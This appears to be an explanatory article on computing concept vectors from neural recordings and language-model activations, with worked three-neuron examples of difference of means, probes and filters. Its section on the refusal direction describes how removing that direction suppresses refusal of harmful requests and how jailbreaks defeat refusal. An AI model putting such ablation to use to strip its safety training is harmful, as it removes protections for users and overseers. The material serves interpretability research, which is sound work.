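# Extracting concept vectors from neural activity, and what is lost when only some neurons are recorded

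## What a concept vector is and what it means to record only part of a network

A concept vector is a direction in the space of a neural network's activity that corresponds to a concept, such as truth, refusal or a category of object. Researchers usually compute one by comparing the network's activity on inputs that have the concept with its activity on inputs that lack it. AI researchers use the vector to monitor what a model is processing, or add it to the model's activity to change its behavior. Neuroscientists apply much the same arithmetic to brain recordings, where it can help translate motor cortex activity into the movements of a prosthesis.

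Researchers differ widely in how much of a network they can record. Anyone who has an AI model's weights, the numbers that are adjusted in training and determine what the model computes, can save all of its activity. Neuroscientists cannot record all of a brain's activity, and people outside the company that runs a commercial AI model often see only its answers. A concept vector computed from part of a network can differ from one computed from the whole network.

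### Neurons, activations and directions

Here, a neuron is one unit of an artificial or biological network, and its activity at a given moment is a number. In a brain, the number is usually a firing rate. Biological neurons emit brief electrical pulses, called spikes, and experimenters smooth the train of spikes over time and often average it over repeated trials to get a rate (Bayones, Narain and Rossi-Pool, 2026, *The geometry of cognition*). An artificial neuron computes its number from the numbers that feed into it.

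Most artificial networks arrange their neurons in layers that work one after another. An activation is a list of the activity of every neuron in one layer, or in one brain region, at one moment. Each activation is a point in activation space, which has one axis per neuron. With three neurons, an activation such as (2, 0, 1) is a point in ordinary three-dimensional space. Four thousand neurons give a space of four thousand dimensions, which nobody can picture, but lengths, angles and arrows between points still work as they do in three.

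Language models need one more term. Most of them are transformers, networks that cut text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keep a list of numbers for each token as it passes through the layers. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this list the residual stream. It works like a running total. It starts as a stock list of numbers for the token in question, and each layer computes something from the current total and adds the result to it. With $h_\ell$ for the total after layer $\ell$,

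$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \text{attention}_\ell + \text{MLP}_\ell,$$

where the attention part mainly moves information between tokens and the MLP part (for multi-layer perceptron) transforms what is already at each one. The list has hundreds of entries in small models and tens of thousands in large ones.

For a residual stream, "neuron" will mean one entry of this list. *Transformer Dynamics* (2025) also treats single entries as units, much as neuroscience treats neurons, but the usage is partly a convenience. Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating the whole space and adjusting the weights to match would leave the model's behaviour unchanged, so in theory no single entry has a meaning of its own. In practice some entries do stand out, which *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, from the AI company Anthropic, tentatively attributes to the algorithm that trains the models.

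A direction in activation space is an arrow, written as a list of numbers the same length as the activation. We compute the dot product of the two lists by multiplying them entry by entry and adding the results. For example, the dot product of (2, 1, 0) and (3, 4, 5) is 6 + 4 + 0 = 10. If the arrow has length 1, the dot product is how far the activation lies along it. A dot product of zero means that the activation and the arrow are perpendicular.

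Neurons also vary together. The covariance of two neurons is the product of their departures from their own averages, averaged over many examples. Suppose each neuron is one unit above its average on half the examples and one unit below on the rest. If they go up and down together, every product is 1, so the covariance is 1. If one is up whenever the other is down, the covariance is −1. If they are unrelated, the products cancel and the covariance is zero. A neuron's covariance with itself is its variance, and the square root of the variance is the standard deviation, the size of a typical departure. The covariances for all pairs of neurons in a layer form a square table. When the table is computed from examples that all share the same label, it is called the within-class covariance.

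People usually supply the labels. A labelled set might be a thousand sentences, each marked true or false and paired with the network's activation on it. Choosing examples is hard because they can differ in more than the intended concept. *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (Nguyen and Leng, 2025) gives the example of "king" and "queen", which differ in gender, first letter and place in a pack of cards. A vector from that pair alone could represent any of these differences.

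### The assumption that a concept is a direction

Concept vectors make sense only if a concept corresponds, at least roughly, to a direction in activation space, an assumption called the linear representation hypothesis. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines a concept as a distinct, reusable unit of information that someone can identify across contexts, whether or not it has a human name. Under the hypothesis, the dot product of the activation with a concept's direction roughly measures how strongly the concept is present, and adding the direction to the activation pushes the model's behaviour accordingly. A stronger form, which *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) writes as a formula, treats the whole activation as a sum of concept vectors, one for each concept present.

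The idea owes much of its appeal to a 2013 finding about word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that stand for words. The arrow from "queen" to "king" was nearly the same as the arrow from "woman" to "man". It is less clear whether such regularities hold in general. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) note in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* that GloVe, a well-known set of embeddings, solved 75% of the analogy questions on one test but under 30% on a larger one.

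Results can also depend on how the researcher defines the concept. One team trained a small language model on records of Othello games, then tried to read the state of the board from its activations with a linear probe, a simple classifier that uses dot products. A probe trained to distinguish black discs from white was 62–75% accurate. When the probe was instead trained to distinguish the current player's discs from the opponent's, it reached 99% at the fourth of the model's seven layers. The model did represent the board linearly, but in terms of whose turn it was rather than disc color.

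Some concepts cannot be captured by a single direction. Several language models arrange the days of the week in a circle. A dot product projects that circle onto a line, so days on opposite sides of the line land on or near the same point, whichever line is chosen. Capturing the circle takes two directions. Lee and colleagues also list spirals, for the numbers in two-digit addition, and concentric shells, for a token's position in a sequence.

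These cases refute the strong form of the hypothesis, that networks represent every concept they use as a direction. The weak form says that networks represent some concepts this way. Lee and colleagues object that hardly anything could refute the weak form, because a defender can always reply that a counterexample is not one of the "some". They propose that any claim of linearity should name the model, the place in it, the concept and the data, so that the claim can be proved wrong. Barez and colleagues treat the hypothesis as an approximation that holds in some settings and not in others, which seems about right. Anyone who computes a concept vector assumes that the approximation holds in their setting, but the calculation produces a vector whether or not it does.

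### A model of an activation, with three neurons

To see what a method does to a concept vector, it helps to know in advance what the right answer is. The following model supplies one:

$$x = y\,a + s\,b + \text{noise}$$

$x$ is the activation, and $y$ is 1 if the concept is present and 0 if not. The list $a$ is the concept's pattern, the direction in which activations move when the concept changes. The number $s$ is a nuisance variable, which varies across examples for reasons other than the concept, and $b$ is the nuisance pattern, the direction in which $s$ moves the activations. The noise is a separate random number for each neuron. We also assume that $s$ averages zero and is unrelated to $y$.

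This forward model comes from neuroimaging. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2014), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, distinguished forward models, which describe how hidden causes produce the data, from backward models, which try to recover the causes from the data. Kindermans, Müller and colleagues (2016), in *Investigating the influence of noise and distractors*, applied the forward model to artificial networks, allowed for many nuisance variables, and noted that the patterns need not be perpendicular. Kindermans, Schütt and colleagues (2017), in *Learning how to explain neural networks*, reduced it to an example with two coordinates and one nuisance variable.

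Three neurons are enough to make the effect of losing one visible. Let the inputs be photographs, let the concept be "contains a dog", and let the nuisance be brightness, as a departure from the average photograph. Set

- the concept's pattern to $a$ = (1, 1, 0),
- the nuisance pattern to $b$ = (0, 1, 1),
- the variance of $s$ to 4,
- the variance of the noise to 1 for each neuron, independently.

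| Neuron | Its activity | What it responds to |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $y$ + noise | dogs only |
| 2 | $y + s$ + noise | dogs and brightness |
| 3 | $s$ + noise | brightness only |

A variance of 4 is a standard deviation of 2, so a typical change in brightness moves neuron 2 twice as far as a dog's presence does. Neuron 3 alone carries no information about dogs.

Both fields constantly encounter neurons like neuron 2. Interpretability researchers call a neuron that responds to several unrelated concepts polysemantic. One explanation, the superposition hypothesis, is that networks represent more concepts than they have neurons, so the patterns cannot all be perpendicular and must share neurons. Bayones and colleagues describe a counterpart in the higher regions of the brain, called mixed selectivity. A neuron there often responds to *combinations* of variables, firing for one thing only in the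 context of another, and a model that only adds its terms leaves that out.

Real data also break the assumption that the nuisance is unrelated to the concept. If most of the dog pictures come from sunny parks, brightness rises with $y$. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) warns that even when a concept has a direction in a language model, the direction recovered from a finite set of examples may contain other factors that happen to occur with the concept.

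### What a partial recording leaves out

A partial recording covers only some of a system's neurons, layers or moments. In the simplest case, certain neurons are missing. If we record only neurons 1 and 2 of the three, each activation becomes a pair of numbers, the projection of the full point onto a plane. More data from those two neurons do not recover the third number. Kang, Canatar and Chung (2025), in *Spectral Analysis of Representational Similarity with Limited Neurons*, separate two sources of error. Repeating trials and averaging reduces the error from trial-to-trial variability, but not the error from sampling only some of the neurons.

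A recording can instead include every neuron but only at certain layers or moments. The choice of layer matters a good deal in language models. Lee and colleagues cite work on a 28-layer model in which probing and steering for concepts such as refusal, sycophancy and truthfulness worked best at the fifteenth layer, so saving only the last layer would have given a weaker result. In brains, the moment matters too. Bayones and colleagues describe an experiment in which an animal had to remember the frequency of a vibration during a delay of a few seconds. Its prefrontal cortex held the frequency throughout, but the pattern of activity that carried it kept changing, so a vector extracted at the start of the delay might not fit the activity at the end.

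Other instruments record sums over many neurons. Electroencephalography (EEG) and magnetoencephalography (MEG) measure electric and magnetic fields outside the skull, and functional MRI tracks blood oxygen in small blocks of tissue. *Spatial specificity of alpha oscillations in the human visual system*, which decodes the direction of a person's attention from MEG, assumes that each sensor picks up activity from all over the brain. For the three neurons, the crudest such sensor would measure only their total activation. It would give the same reading for (1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1), even though the first neuron responds to dogs and the third to brightness.

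In the most limited case, an observer sees only outputs, as when someone types questions into a chatbot and reads the replies. Barez and colleagues call the study of such input–output pairs behavioural, as opposed to mechanistic. Such study can show that a model refuses certain requests, but it provides no activations from which to compute a refusal direction.

Someone who has the weights of a model with 96 layers, as GPT-3 has, can save the residual stream after every layer for every token, along with the activations of the neurons inside each layer, limited mainly by disk space. They can run the same text again and get the same numbers, or change one value and measure the effect. Bayones and colleagues report that modern electrodes sample hundreds or thousands of neurons in a brain at once, but a region may hold millions. Recording a thousand neurons out of five million captures one in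 five thousand. The experimenter can't choose which ones, because an electrode picks up the cells that happen to lie near it. Software then uses the shapes of the spikes to estimate which ones came from the same cell.

### Detecting, describing and changing

People want concept vectors for at least three purposes, and a vector that serves one of them well may serve another badly.

Detection means telling from an activation whether the concept is present. A detector is judged only by how well its score separates the two classes, so it can use any neuron that improves the score, whatever that neuron responds to. Description means finding the concept's pattern, which is how activity moves when the concept changes and which neurons take part. Haufe and colleagues give the example of a surgeon deciding where to cut out brain tissue, who has to know where a function originates. By contrast, a paralysed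 patient who communicates through a brain–computer interface needs the device to read their state correctly, even if its weights are a poor map of the brain. The best weights for reading out a concept are called its filter, and they generally point in a different direction from its pattern.

In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, Yao, Li and Liu (2026) argue that a shift in activity and a readout of activity are different mathematical objects, even though a computer stores both as lists of the same length. The two change differently when the units change. If we record neuron 1 on a scale that doubles its values, the first entry of the shift doubles, but the first weight of the readout must halve to keep the score the same.

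The remaining purpose is to change behaviour, either by steering, which adds the vector to the activations while the model runs, or by ablation, which removes the part of the activations that lies along it. Detecting a concept with a vector does not show that the vector affects behaviour, because a layer may contain information that no later layer uses. Lee and colleagues therefore want every claim of linearity to specify whether it is about how a representation is formed or how it is used. Nguyen and Leng report that in earlier work on making a model more truthful, directions from trained probes steered it significantly worse than plain differences between activations did.

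Successful steering doesn't show that a vector fully describes how a network represents a concept either. Researchers have found a direction that moves language models towards or away from refusing requests, but Barez and colleagues caution that it may be only one of several structures that carry refusal. Missing neurons also affect detection, description and steering differently. A detector can still work without a neuron if the others carry enough information about the concept, but a description will be incomplete, because a vector computed from neurons 1 and 2 has no entry for neuron 3. Steering requires changing neurons' activity as well as recording it, and an MEG scanner cannot do this for even one neuron.

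## Difference of means, step by step

The most common way to compute a concept vector in a language model takes only averages and a subtraction.

1. Collect examples that have the concept and examples that lack it.
2. Run the network on every example and save the activation at one chosen layer. A text gives one activation per token, so either pick one token (often the last) or average over several.
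3. Average the activations in each set, neuron by neuron.
4. Subtract the average for the examples without the concept from the average for the examples with it.
5. If only the direction matters, divide the result by its length.

We can do this by hand for the three neurons with just four photographs if we set the noise to zero. Let the brightness $s$ be 2 in a bright photograph and −2 in a dark one.

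| Photograph | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog, bright | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| dog, dark | 1 | −1 | −2 |
| no dog, bright | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| no dog, dark | 0 | −2 | −2 |

The dog photographs average (1, 1, 0) and the others average (0, 0, 0). The difference is (1, 1, 0), which is the concept's pattern $a$. Brightness cancels because each set has one bright and one dark photograph. Dividing the difference by its length, √2, gives about (0.71, 0.71, 0).

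Now suppose three out of every four dog photographs are bright. Their average brightness is 1 and their average activation is (1, 2, 1), so the difference is (1, 2, 1). Neuron 3 seems to respond to dogs, though it responds only to brightness. Any property whose average differs between the two sets enters the vector this way, including topic, text length and punctuation. A thousand more photographs in the same proportions would only give a more precise estimate of (1, 2, 1).

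Researchers usually compare two vectors by their cosine similarity, which is the dot product divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. For (1, 2, 1) and (1, 1, 0) it is 3/(√6 × √2), or about 0.87.

### Layer, token and length

Even a single layer has several lists of numbers to choose from. In *A Language Model's Guide Through Latent Space*, von Rütte, Anagnostidis and colleagues (2024) explain that earlier work had used the residual stream, a rescaled copy of it, or the outputs of attention heads, the parallel units that make up the attention part of a layer. They chose the rescaled copy because it detected concepts slightly better in early experiments, and they picked the layer by detection accuracy.

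Which tokens to use depends on the concept. Whether a model is complying with a request shows at the start of its reply, in openings like "Sorry, I cannot", so von Rütte and colleagues took the first 16 tokens of each reply and treated each token as a separate example. Many earlier studies used only the last token, which can draw on everything before it through attention. Averaging over many tokens evens out fluctuations from one token to the next, but it dilutes a concept that shows at only a few of them. In the tests by von Rütte and colleagues, difference of means was about as accurate with one token as with 16.

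A poorly chosen layer can do more damage. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) compared vectors from different sets of exam questions in Gemma 3 12B, a Google model. Vectors from two of the sets and from the pooled data had cosines of 0.72–0.91 with one another. The vector from another set, BBH, was taken at layer 3 and aligned with none of them. The different questions or the very early layer could explain the mismatch, and this comparison doesn't separate the two.

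Normalising discards the length of the vector, which measures how far apart the two averages are. Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025), in *Steering Awareness*, keep the original length when they steer, so that the data determine the size of the change at a steering strength of 1.

### How many examples it takes

Even with perfectly balanced sets, a finite sample gives a vector that is somewhat off. The size of the error follows from the within-class covariance $S$. The sum of its diagonal, written $\mathrm{tr}(S)$ for "trace", is the neurons' total variance. It equals the expected squared distance between one activation and the average of its class. Averaging $n$ independent examples divides that squared distance by $n$. Both class averages have an error of this size, and squared errors add when the errors are independent, so for the estimated vector $d$

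$$\mathbb{E}\,|d-a|^2 = \frac{2\,\mathrm{tr}(S)}{n},$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over possible samples. *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (2025) proves the version in which the concept examples stay fixed and a researcher draws only the comparison examples at random. Only one average then varies, so the factor of 2 disappears.

To turn this into a cosine, note that a random error in a space of thousands of dimensions is almost always nearly perpendicular to $a$. By Pythagoras, the squared length of $d$ is then about $|a|^2 + 2\,\mathrm{tr}(S)/n$. The cosine between $d$ and $a$ is about $|a|/|d|$, which gives

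$$\cos(d,a) \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{1+\dfrac{2\,\mathrm{tr}(S)}{n|a|^2}}}.$$

Take 4,096 neurons, each with variance 1, and a concept with $|a|$ = 10. If the effect is spread evenly, the concept moves each neuron by 10/64, or about 0.16 of a standard deviation. The total variance is 4,096 and $|a|^2$ is 100, so the fraction under the root is 81.92/$n$.

| Examples per class | Expected cosine with the true vector |
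|---|---|
| 10 | 0.33 |
| 100 | 0.74 |
| 1,000 | 0.96 |

A cosine of 0.33 is poor, but two random directions in this space typically have a cosine of about 0.016 in magnitude, so even ten examples per class give some information about the concept's direction.

Real concepts are often easier to estimate than this one. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) compared vectors from small samples with a reference vector from 500 pairs of examples. For most datasets, the cosine passed 0.9 with 100 pairs and 0.95 with 150. These cosines are probably slightly too high, since the small samples seem to have come from the same 500 pairs as the reference.

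The formula assumes that the examples are independent. Sixteen tokens from one reply resemble each other, so they count as fewer than sixteen independent examples. It also assumes that both classes have the same covariance; if they don't, $2\,\mathrm{tr}(S)$ becomes the sum of the two traces. The step to the cosine assumes that the error is spread over many directions, which can be far from true in language models. *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?* (Khan, Ather and colleagues, 2026) reports that in two small Qwen models, a single direction held over 99% of the variance of activations on emotionally neutral text. When one direction dominates, the cosine can vary a lot from one sample to the next. The formula also treats $a$ as the difference between the two populations' averages, so it doesn't account for confounds such as the sunny dog photographs.

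### Matched pairs

One way to reduce the error is to collect examples in pairs that are as alike as possible except for the concept. Earlier work had built steering vectors from a single pair of prompts. *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (2023) averaged the differences over hundreds of pairs to reduce the noise. The method is still called contrastive activation addition, often shortened to CAA.

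The average of the paired differences equals the difference of the two averages, so pairing doesn't change the calculation. It reduces the error because whatever the two members of a pair share cancels out. In the three-neuron model, the neurons' variances within a class are 1, 5 and 5, so the expected squared error with $n$ unmatched photographs per class is 2 × 11/$n$ = 22/$n$. If the two photographs in each pair have the same brightness, only the noise remains, so each neuron's difference has variance 2 and the expected squared error falls to 6/$n$. Ten matched pairs therefore give about the same expected squared error as 37 unmatched photographs per class.

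*A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* (2025) considers an idealised case in which the members of each pair differ by a simple shift. The mean difference recovers this shift. Some researchers instead use the direction in which the differences vary most, which may not recover it.

### Subtracting a general average

Some concepts, such as London, have no natural opposite, so it is hard to choose texts to contrast with them. Averaging the activations for London texts is not enough, because language-model activations sit well away from the origin in a consistent direction, and that offset would dominate the vector. *Improving Activation Steering in Language Models with Mean-Centring* (2023) therefore subtracts a general average of the model's activations. A researcher then needs only examples that show the behaviour, though on GPT-J the method did not help at every layer.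 Fonseca Rivera and Africa similarly take the activation on "Tell me about London" and subtract the average for 152 neutral words.

A general average can contain some of the concept. If a fifth of ordinary photographs show dogs, subtracting the average for ordinary photographs from the average for dog photographs gives 0.8 × (1, 1, 0). The vector is shorter, but its direction is right as long as the ordinary photographs match the dog photographs in everything else. With related concepts, the choice of baseline changes what the vector represents. Subtracting the average over many emotions from the vector for joy removes whatever all the emotions have in common.

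### Removing what varies in neutral text

A more aggressive correction removes the directions in which activations vary when the concept is absent. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues applied it to Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (2026). For each of 171 emotions, the model wrote 12 stories on each of 100 topics. The researchers averaged the residual stream over each story from the 50th token on, by which point the emotion should be apparent. They then averaged over the 1,200 stories for each emotion and subtracted the mean across emotions.

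They then ran the model on neutral transcripts and computed the principal components of its activations, which are perpendicular directions ordered by how much the data vary along them. They took enough of the leading components to cover 50% of the variance and removed the part of each emotion vector that lay along them. They report that the correction reduced fluctuation from token to token, and that their qualitative findings also held without the correction.

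The correction helped much more in Khan and colleagues' models. They computed vectors for eight emotions and scored each by AUROC, the probability that a random text with the emotion scores higher than a random text without it (guessing gives 0.5). The correction raised the average AUROC across layers and emotions from 0.616 to 0.883 in the smaller model and from 0.611 to 0.891 in the larger. They also combined the emotion vectors into a positive-minus-negative direction. On tweets, its cosine with a vector computed directly from sentiment labels rose from 0.076 to 0.717 in the smaller model. The uncorrected direction was almost perpendicular to the sentiment vector, presumably because the neutral component dominated it.

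But the correction didn't consistently help probes trained to predict sentiment from all eight emotion scores. A probe can cancel a nuisance shared by the scores by weighting some positively and others negatively, which may be why these probes didn't need the correction.

In the three-neuron model, activations without dogs vary mostly along the brightness pattern (0, 1, 1). Removing that direction from a perfectly estimated dog vector (1, 1, 0) leaves (1, 0.5, −0.5). The new vector is a better dog detector because its dot product with (0, 1, 1) is zero, so brightness doesn't affect its output. But it describes the effect of dogs less accurately, since it gives neuron 3 a negative weight even though dogs have no effect on that neuron.

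### Robust averages and normalised differences

A single faulty reading can distort an average. Among a hundred dog photographs, one faulty reading of 500 on neuron 3 shifts that entry of the average by 5, five times the effect of a dog on neuron 1. The geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the examples, is less sensitive to such errors. *Geometric Median Matching for Robust k-Subset Selection from Noisy Data* (2025) gives its breakdown point as one half, meaning that corrupted examples can't move it arbitrarily far while they are a minority. *Robust Moment-Based Estimation via Spectral Gradient Reweighting* (2026) reports simulations in which the error of the ordinary mean grew almost linearly with the share of outliers. Medians were much more stable, though their error also grew.

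The need for this is less clear in language models. When Fonseca Rivera and Africa replaced means with geometric medians in Gemma 2 9B, the resulting vectors had a cosine similarity of 0.937 with the originals. A median can also discard information about the concept. If a neuron fires on only a third of dog photographs, its median response to them is zero.

A different argument starts from probability. Nguyen and Leng rescale every paired difference to length 1 and treat the results as random draws around the concept's direction $\mu$. They assume a von Mises–Fisher distribution, roughly a bell curve on the surface of a sphere, with density proportional to $e^{\kappa\,\mu\cdot u}$ at the point $u$. A larger $\kappa$ means draws closer to $\mu$. The probability of observing $u_1, \dots, u_k$ is then proportional to

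$$e^{\kappa\,\mu\cdot(u_1+\dots+u_k)}.$$

This is largest when $\mu$ points the same way as the sum. So we get the maximum-likelihood direction, the one that makes the data most probable, by rescaling each difference to the same length and adding the results. A pair with a very large difference then counts no more than any other, unlike in the plain average.

In tests on truthfulness and utility, Nguyen and Leng found that the two methods gave closely aligned directions in the middle to final layers, even with six examples, which gives some support to the plain version too. But the methods can still disagree. If we pair the bright dog with the dark dogless photograph, and the dark dog with the bright dogless one, the differences are (1, 5, 4) and (1, −3, −4), and their plain average is (1, 1, 0). Rescaling the differences before averaging gives a direction of about (1, 0.52, −0.48), close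 to the result of removing the brightness direction. Under the distribution, the differences should scatter evenly around the concept, but here they don't, because the brightness pattern is not perpendicular to the dog pattern.

### The refusal direction

The best-known vector from this method concerns refusal. Developers train chat models to decline harmful requests. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, credits Arditi and colleagues with establishing in 2024 that a single direction controls refusal. In 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters, Arditi's team showed that removing this direction suppresses refusal of harmful requests, and adding it makes a model refuse harmless ones.

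In early experiments, they ran a model on 512 harmful and 512 harmless instructions and saved the residual stream at the last token, after the model had read the whole request. They subtracted one average from the other at each layer to get a candidate vector, normalised the candidates, tested them on a separate set of harmful instructions and kept the best. They found that 32 instructions of each kind gave good results. In the formula above, a cosine of 0.9 at $n$ = 32 requires $2\,\mathrm{tr}(S)/|a|^2$ to be about 7.5, against 82 in the 4,096-neuron example. If "good results" needed a vector that accurate, refusal must stand out strongly from the other variation.

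To remove a direction $\hat r$ of length 1 from an activation $x$, they computed

$$x' = x - (\hat r\cdot x)\,\hat r.$$

If the dog vector is (0.71, 0.71, 0) and the activation is (2, 0, 1), their dot product is √2. The part to subtract is √2 times the dog vector, or (1, 1, 0). Subtracting it from the activation leaves (1, −1, 1), whose dot product with the dog vector is zero.

Harmful and harmless instructions differ both in harmfulness and in whether the model refuses them. *Minionese* describes later work by Zhao and colleagues (2025) that separated the two. They found a harmfulness direction at the instruction and a refusal direction at the tokens after it. Given a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around its safety training, the model could stop refusing while still representing the request as harmful.

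The refusal direction is also not unique. Wollschläger and colleagues (2025) found cones of directions that could each control refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computed separate vectors for 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals for safety reasons and for lack of ability. The vectors pointed in distinct directions, but steering with any of them produced nearly the same trade-off between refusing more of the requests a model should refuse and refusing requests it should answer.

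*Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) criticizes steering for adding the same vector regardless of how strongly the model was already inclined to refuse. Two prompts can therefore end up at quite different levels of refusal. An affine function is a linear function plus a constant, and the constant serves as the baseline for measuring refusal.

### Persona vectors and the Assistant Axis

Chen and colleagues (2025) extended the approach to persona vectors, which are directions for character traits such as sycophancy or a tendency to hallucinate. Researchers can use these vectors to monitor a trait or steer it. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) used similar methods to compute a vector for the helpful character that chat models play by default. It studied Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B.

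The researchers compared a model's default character with other characters it was told to play. With help from another AI model, they listed 275 roles, such as jester, oracle and hive. For each role they used five system prompts, the standing instructions that precede a conversation, and asked the same 240 questions under each prompt, which gave 1,200 replies per role. They collected another 1,200 replies from the default character by asking the same questions with neutral system prompts or none.

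A language model then judged whether each reply played the role. A model told to be a pirate may still answer as an ordinary assistant, and including those replies would bring the two averages closer together. For each role with at least ten usable replies, the researchers averaged the residual stream over all tokens of those replies. The Assistant Axis is the default average minus the average of the vectors for fully played roles. At the middle layer, its cosine similarity with the leading principal component of the role vectors was above 0.71 in all three models. Lu and colleagues still recommend the difference of means for other models, where that component might represent something else.

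Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026), in *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, repeated the procedure in 31 languages on Qwen3-32B, with only 30 roles and 50 questions. Their English axis had a cosine similarity of 0.964 with the published one, so using fewer roles and questions changed the axis little. The axes from two independent English runs had a cosine similarity of 0.969, compared with 0.886 for two Swahili runs. The Swahili axes were probably noisier because far fewer replies passed the judge in languages with little text on the web (38%, against 82% in those with the most).

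The differences between languages were much larger. Cosines with the English axis ranged from 0.911 for Spanish to 0.378 for Swahili. Sampling error can't explain the Swahili figure. If two estimates each have cosine $c$ with the true vector and their errors are independent, the cosine between them should be about $c^2$. The repeat runs therefore imply a cosine with the true vector of about 0.98 for the English axis and 0.94 for the Swahili one. If both axes were estimates of the same direction, the cosine between them should be about 0.98 × 0.94, or 0.93. However, all the non-English prompts were machine translations that no human had checked, so part of the gap may come from the translations.

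## Trained probes, and why their weights differ from the concept's direction

A researcher can also get a concept vector by training a linear probe to tell activations with the concept from activations without it. The probe takes the dot product of the activation with a list of weights $w$, adds a constant $c$, and predicts that the concept is present if the total is above zero:

$$\text{score}(x) = w\cdot x + c.$$

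A probe's weights are a direction in activation space. Been Kim and colleagues introduced such directions in 2018 as concept activation vectors, and used them to test how much an image classifier's predictions depend on a concept people can name, such as stripes. Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) write in *Probing the Probes* that trained probes are arguably still the most widely used method for computing concept vectors from labelled examples.

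For the three neurons, the difference of means is (1, 1, 0), and the best probe is (1, 5/9, −4/9). The probe detects dogs much better than the difference of means does, but it gives the third neuron a negative weight even though that neuron doesn't respond to dogs.

### What a probe optimises

Logistic regression converts the score into a probability, $1/(1+e^{-\text{score}})$, and finds the weights that maximize the probability of the training labels. The loss for each example is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the probe gives to the correct label. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.1 and a probability of 0.01 gives a loss of 4.6, so confident mistakes dominate the total loss.

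A linear support vector machine (SVM) uses a cost that drops to exactly zero. With $t$ = 1 for examples of the concept and −1 for the others, an example costs

$$\max(0,\; 1 - t\cdot\text{score}).$$

An example on the correct side of the boundary adds nothing to the loss if its score has an absolute value of at least 1, so the examples near the boundary or on the wrong side of it determine the solution. The SVM also penalizes long weight vectors. An example's distance from the boundary is its score divided by the length of $w$, so shorter weights leave a wider gap, or margin, between the classes.

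Fisher's discriminant needs no step-by-step training. It maximises the squared distance between the two class averages along $w$, divided by the variance within a class along $w$:

$$d'^2 = \frac{(w\cdot a)^2}{w^{\top} S\, w}.$$

Here $a$ is the difference between the class averages, $S$ is the within-class covariance, and $w^{\top} S\, w$ is the variance of the score among examples with the same label. The ratio is the squared discriminability.

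We can find the best $w$ in a few lines. Doubling $w$ changes nothing in the ratio, so we can fix $w\cdot a$ at 1 and look for the smallest variance. A small change $u$ to the weights changes the variance by about $2\,u\cdot(Sw)$. At the minimum this must be zero for every $u$ that leaves $w\cdot a$ alone, which means for every $u$ perpendicular to $a$. That is possible only if $Sw$ points along $a$. Apart from its length, then,

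$$w = S^{-1}a,$$

where $S^{-1}$ is the inverse of $S$, the table that undoes multiplication by $S$.

The other two probes, logistic regression and SVMs, often learn similar weights. If the activations in each class follow a bell curve with the same covariance, the log odds that the concept is present are a linear function of $x$ with weights $S^{-1}a$, which logistic regression finds given enough data. Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2025) prove in *Navigating Neural Space* that if two weight vectors give the same average scores, the one whose scores vary less within a class has the lower expected loss in logistic regression. A similar argument applies to SVMs. All three methods therefore favor weights that cancel nuisance variation.

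### The discriminant for the three neurons

Neuron 1 has only noise, with variance 1. Brightness adds a variance of 4 to each of the other two neurons and makes them vary together, so

$$S=\begin{pmatrix}1&0&0\\0&5&4\\0&4&5\end{pmatrix}.$$

The equation $Sw = a$ with $a = (1, 1, 0)$ is three equations. The first gives $w_1 = 1$. The third, $4w_2 + 5w_3 = 0$, gives $w_3 = -\tfrac45 w_2$. Substituting that into the second, $5w_2 + 4w_3 = 1$, gives $w_2 = 5/9$ and $w_3 = -4/9$.

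The weight on neuron 3 is nearly as large as the weight on neuron 2. A bright photograph raises the activity of both neurons, so when neuron 2's activity is high, neuron 3's activity helps show whether a dog or the light is responsible. Subtracting some of neuron 3's activity removes most of the effect of brightness from the score.

To compare the two vectors, it is easier to multiply the discriminant by 9.

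| Readout | Change in score with a dog | Variance from brightness | Variance from noise | Squared discriminability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| difference of means (1, 1, 0) | 2 | 4 | 2 | 4/6 = 2/3 |
| discriminant (9, 5, −4) | 14 | 4 | 122 | 196/126 = 14/9 |

If noise and brightness are both normally distributed, these figures correspond to an AUROC of about 0.72 for the difference of means and 0.81 for the discriminant. Neuron 1 alone has a squared discriminability of 1, so adding neuron 2 with equal weight makes detection worse.

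The discriminant doesn't cancel brightness completely. The vector (1, 0.5, −0.5), which we got earlier by removing the brightness direction from the dog vector, cancels it completely but has a slightly lower squared discriminability, 1.5. When both vectors are scaled so that a dog changes the score by the same amount, cancelling the remaining brightness adds more variance from noise than it removes from brightness.

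### Filters and patterns

*On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* calls the probe's weights, here (1, 5/9, −4/9) for dogs, a filter, and the concept's direction, here (1, 1, 0), a pattern. A filter has to amplify the concept's effect and suppress everything else, and you can't tell from a single weight how much of it serves each purpose. The size and sign of a neuron's weight therefore don't show whether the neuron responds to the concept.

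The mismatch can be worse than in the dog example. In one of the paper's examples, two classes differ in their average on the first of two channels and not at all on the second. The best weights are (1, 2), so the channel that carries no information about the class gets the larger weight. These weights raise the correlation between the score and the label from 0.83, for the first channel alone, to 0.92.

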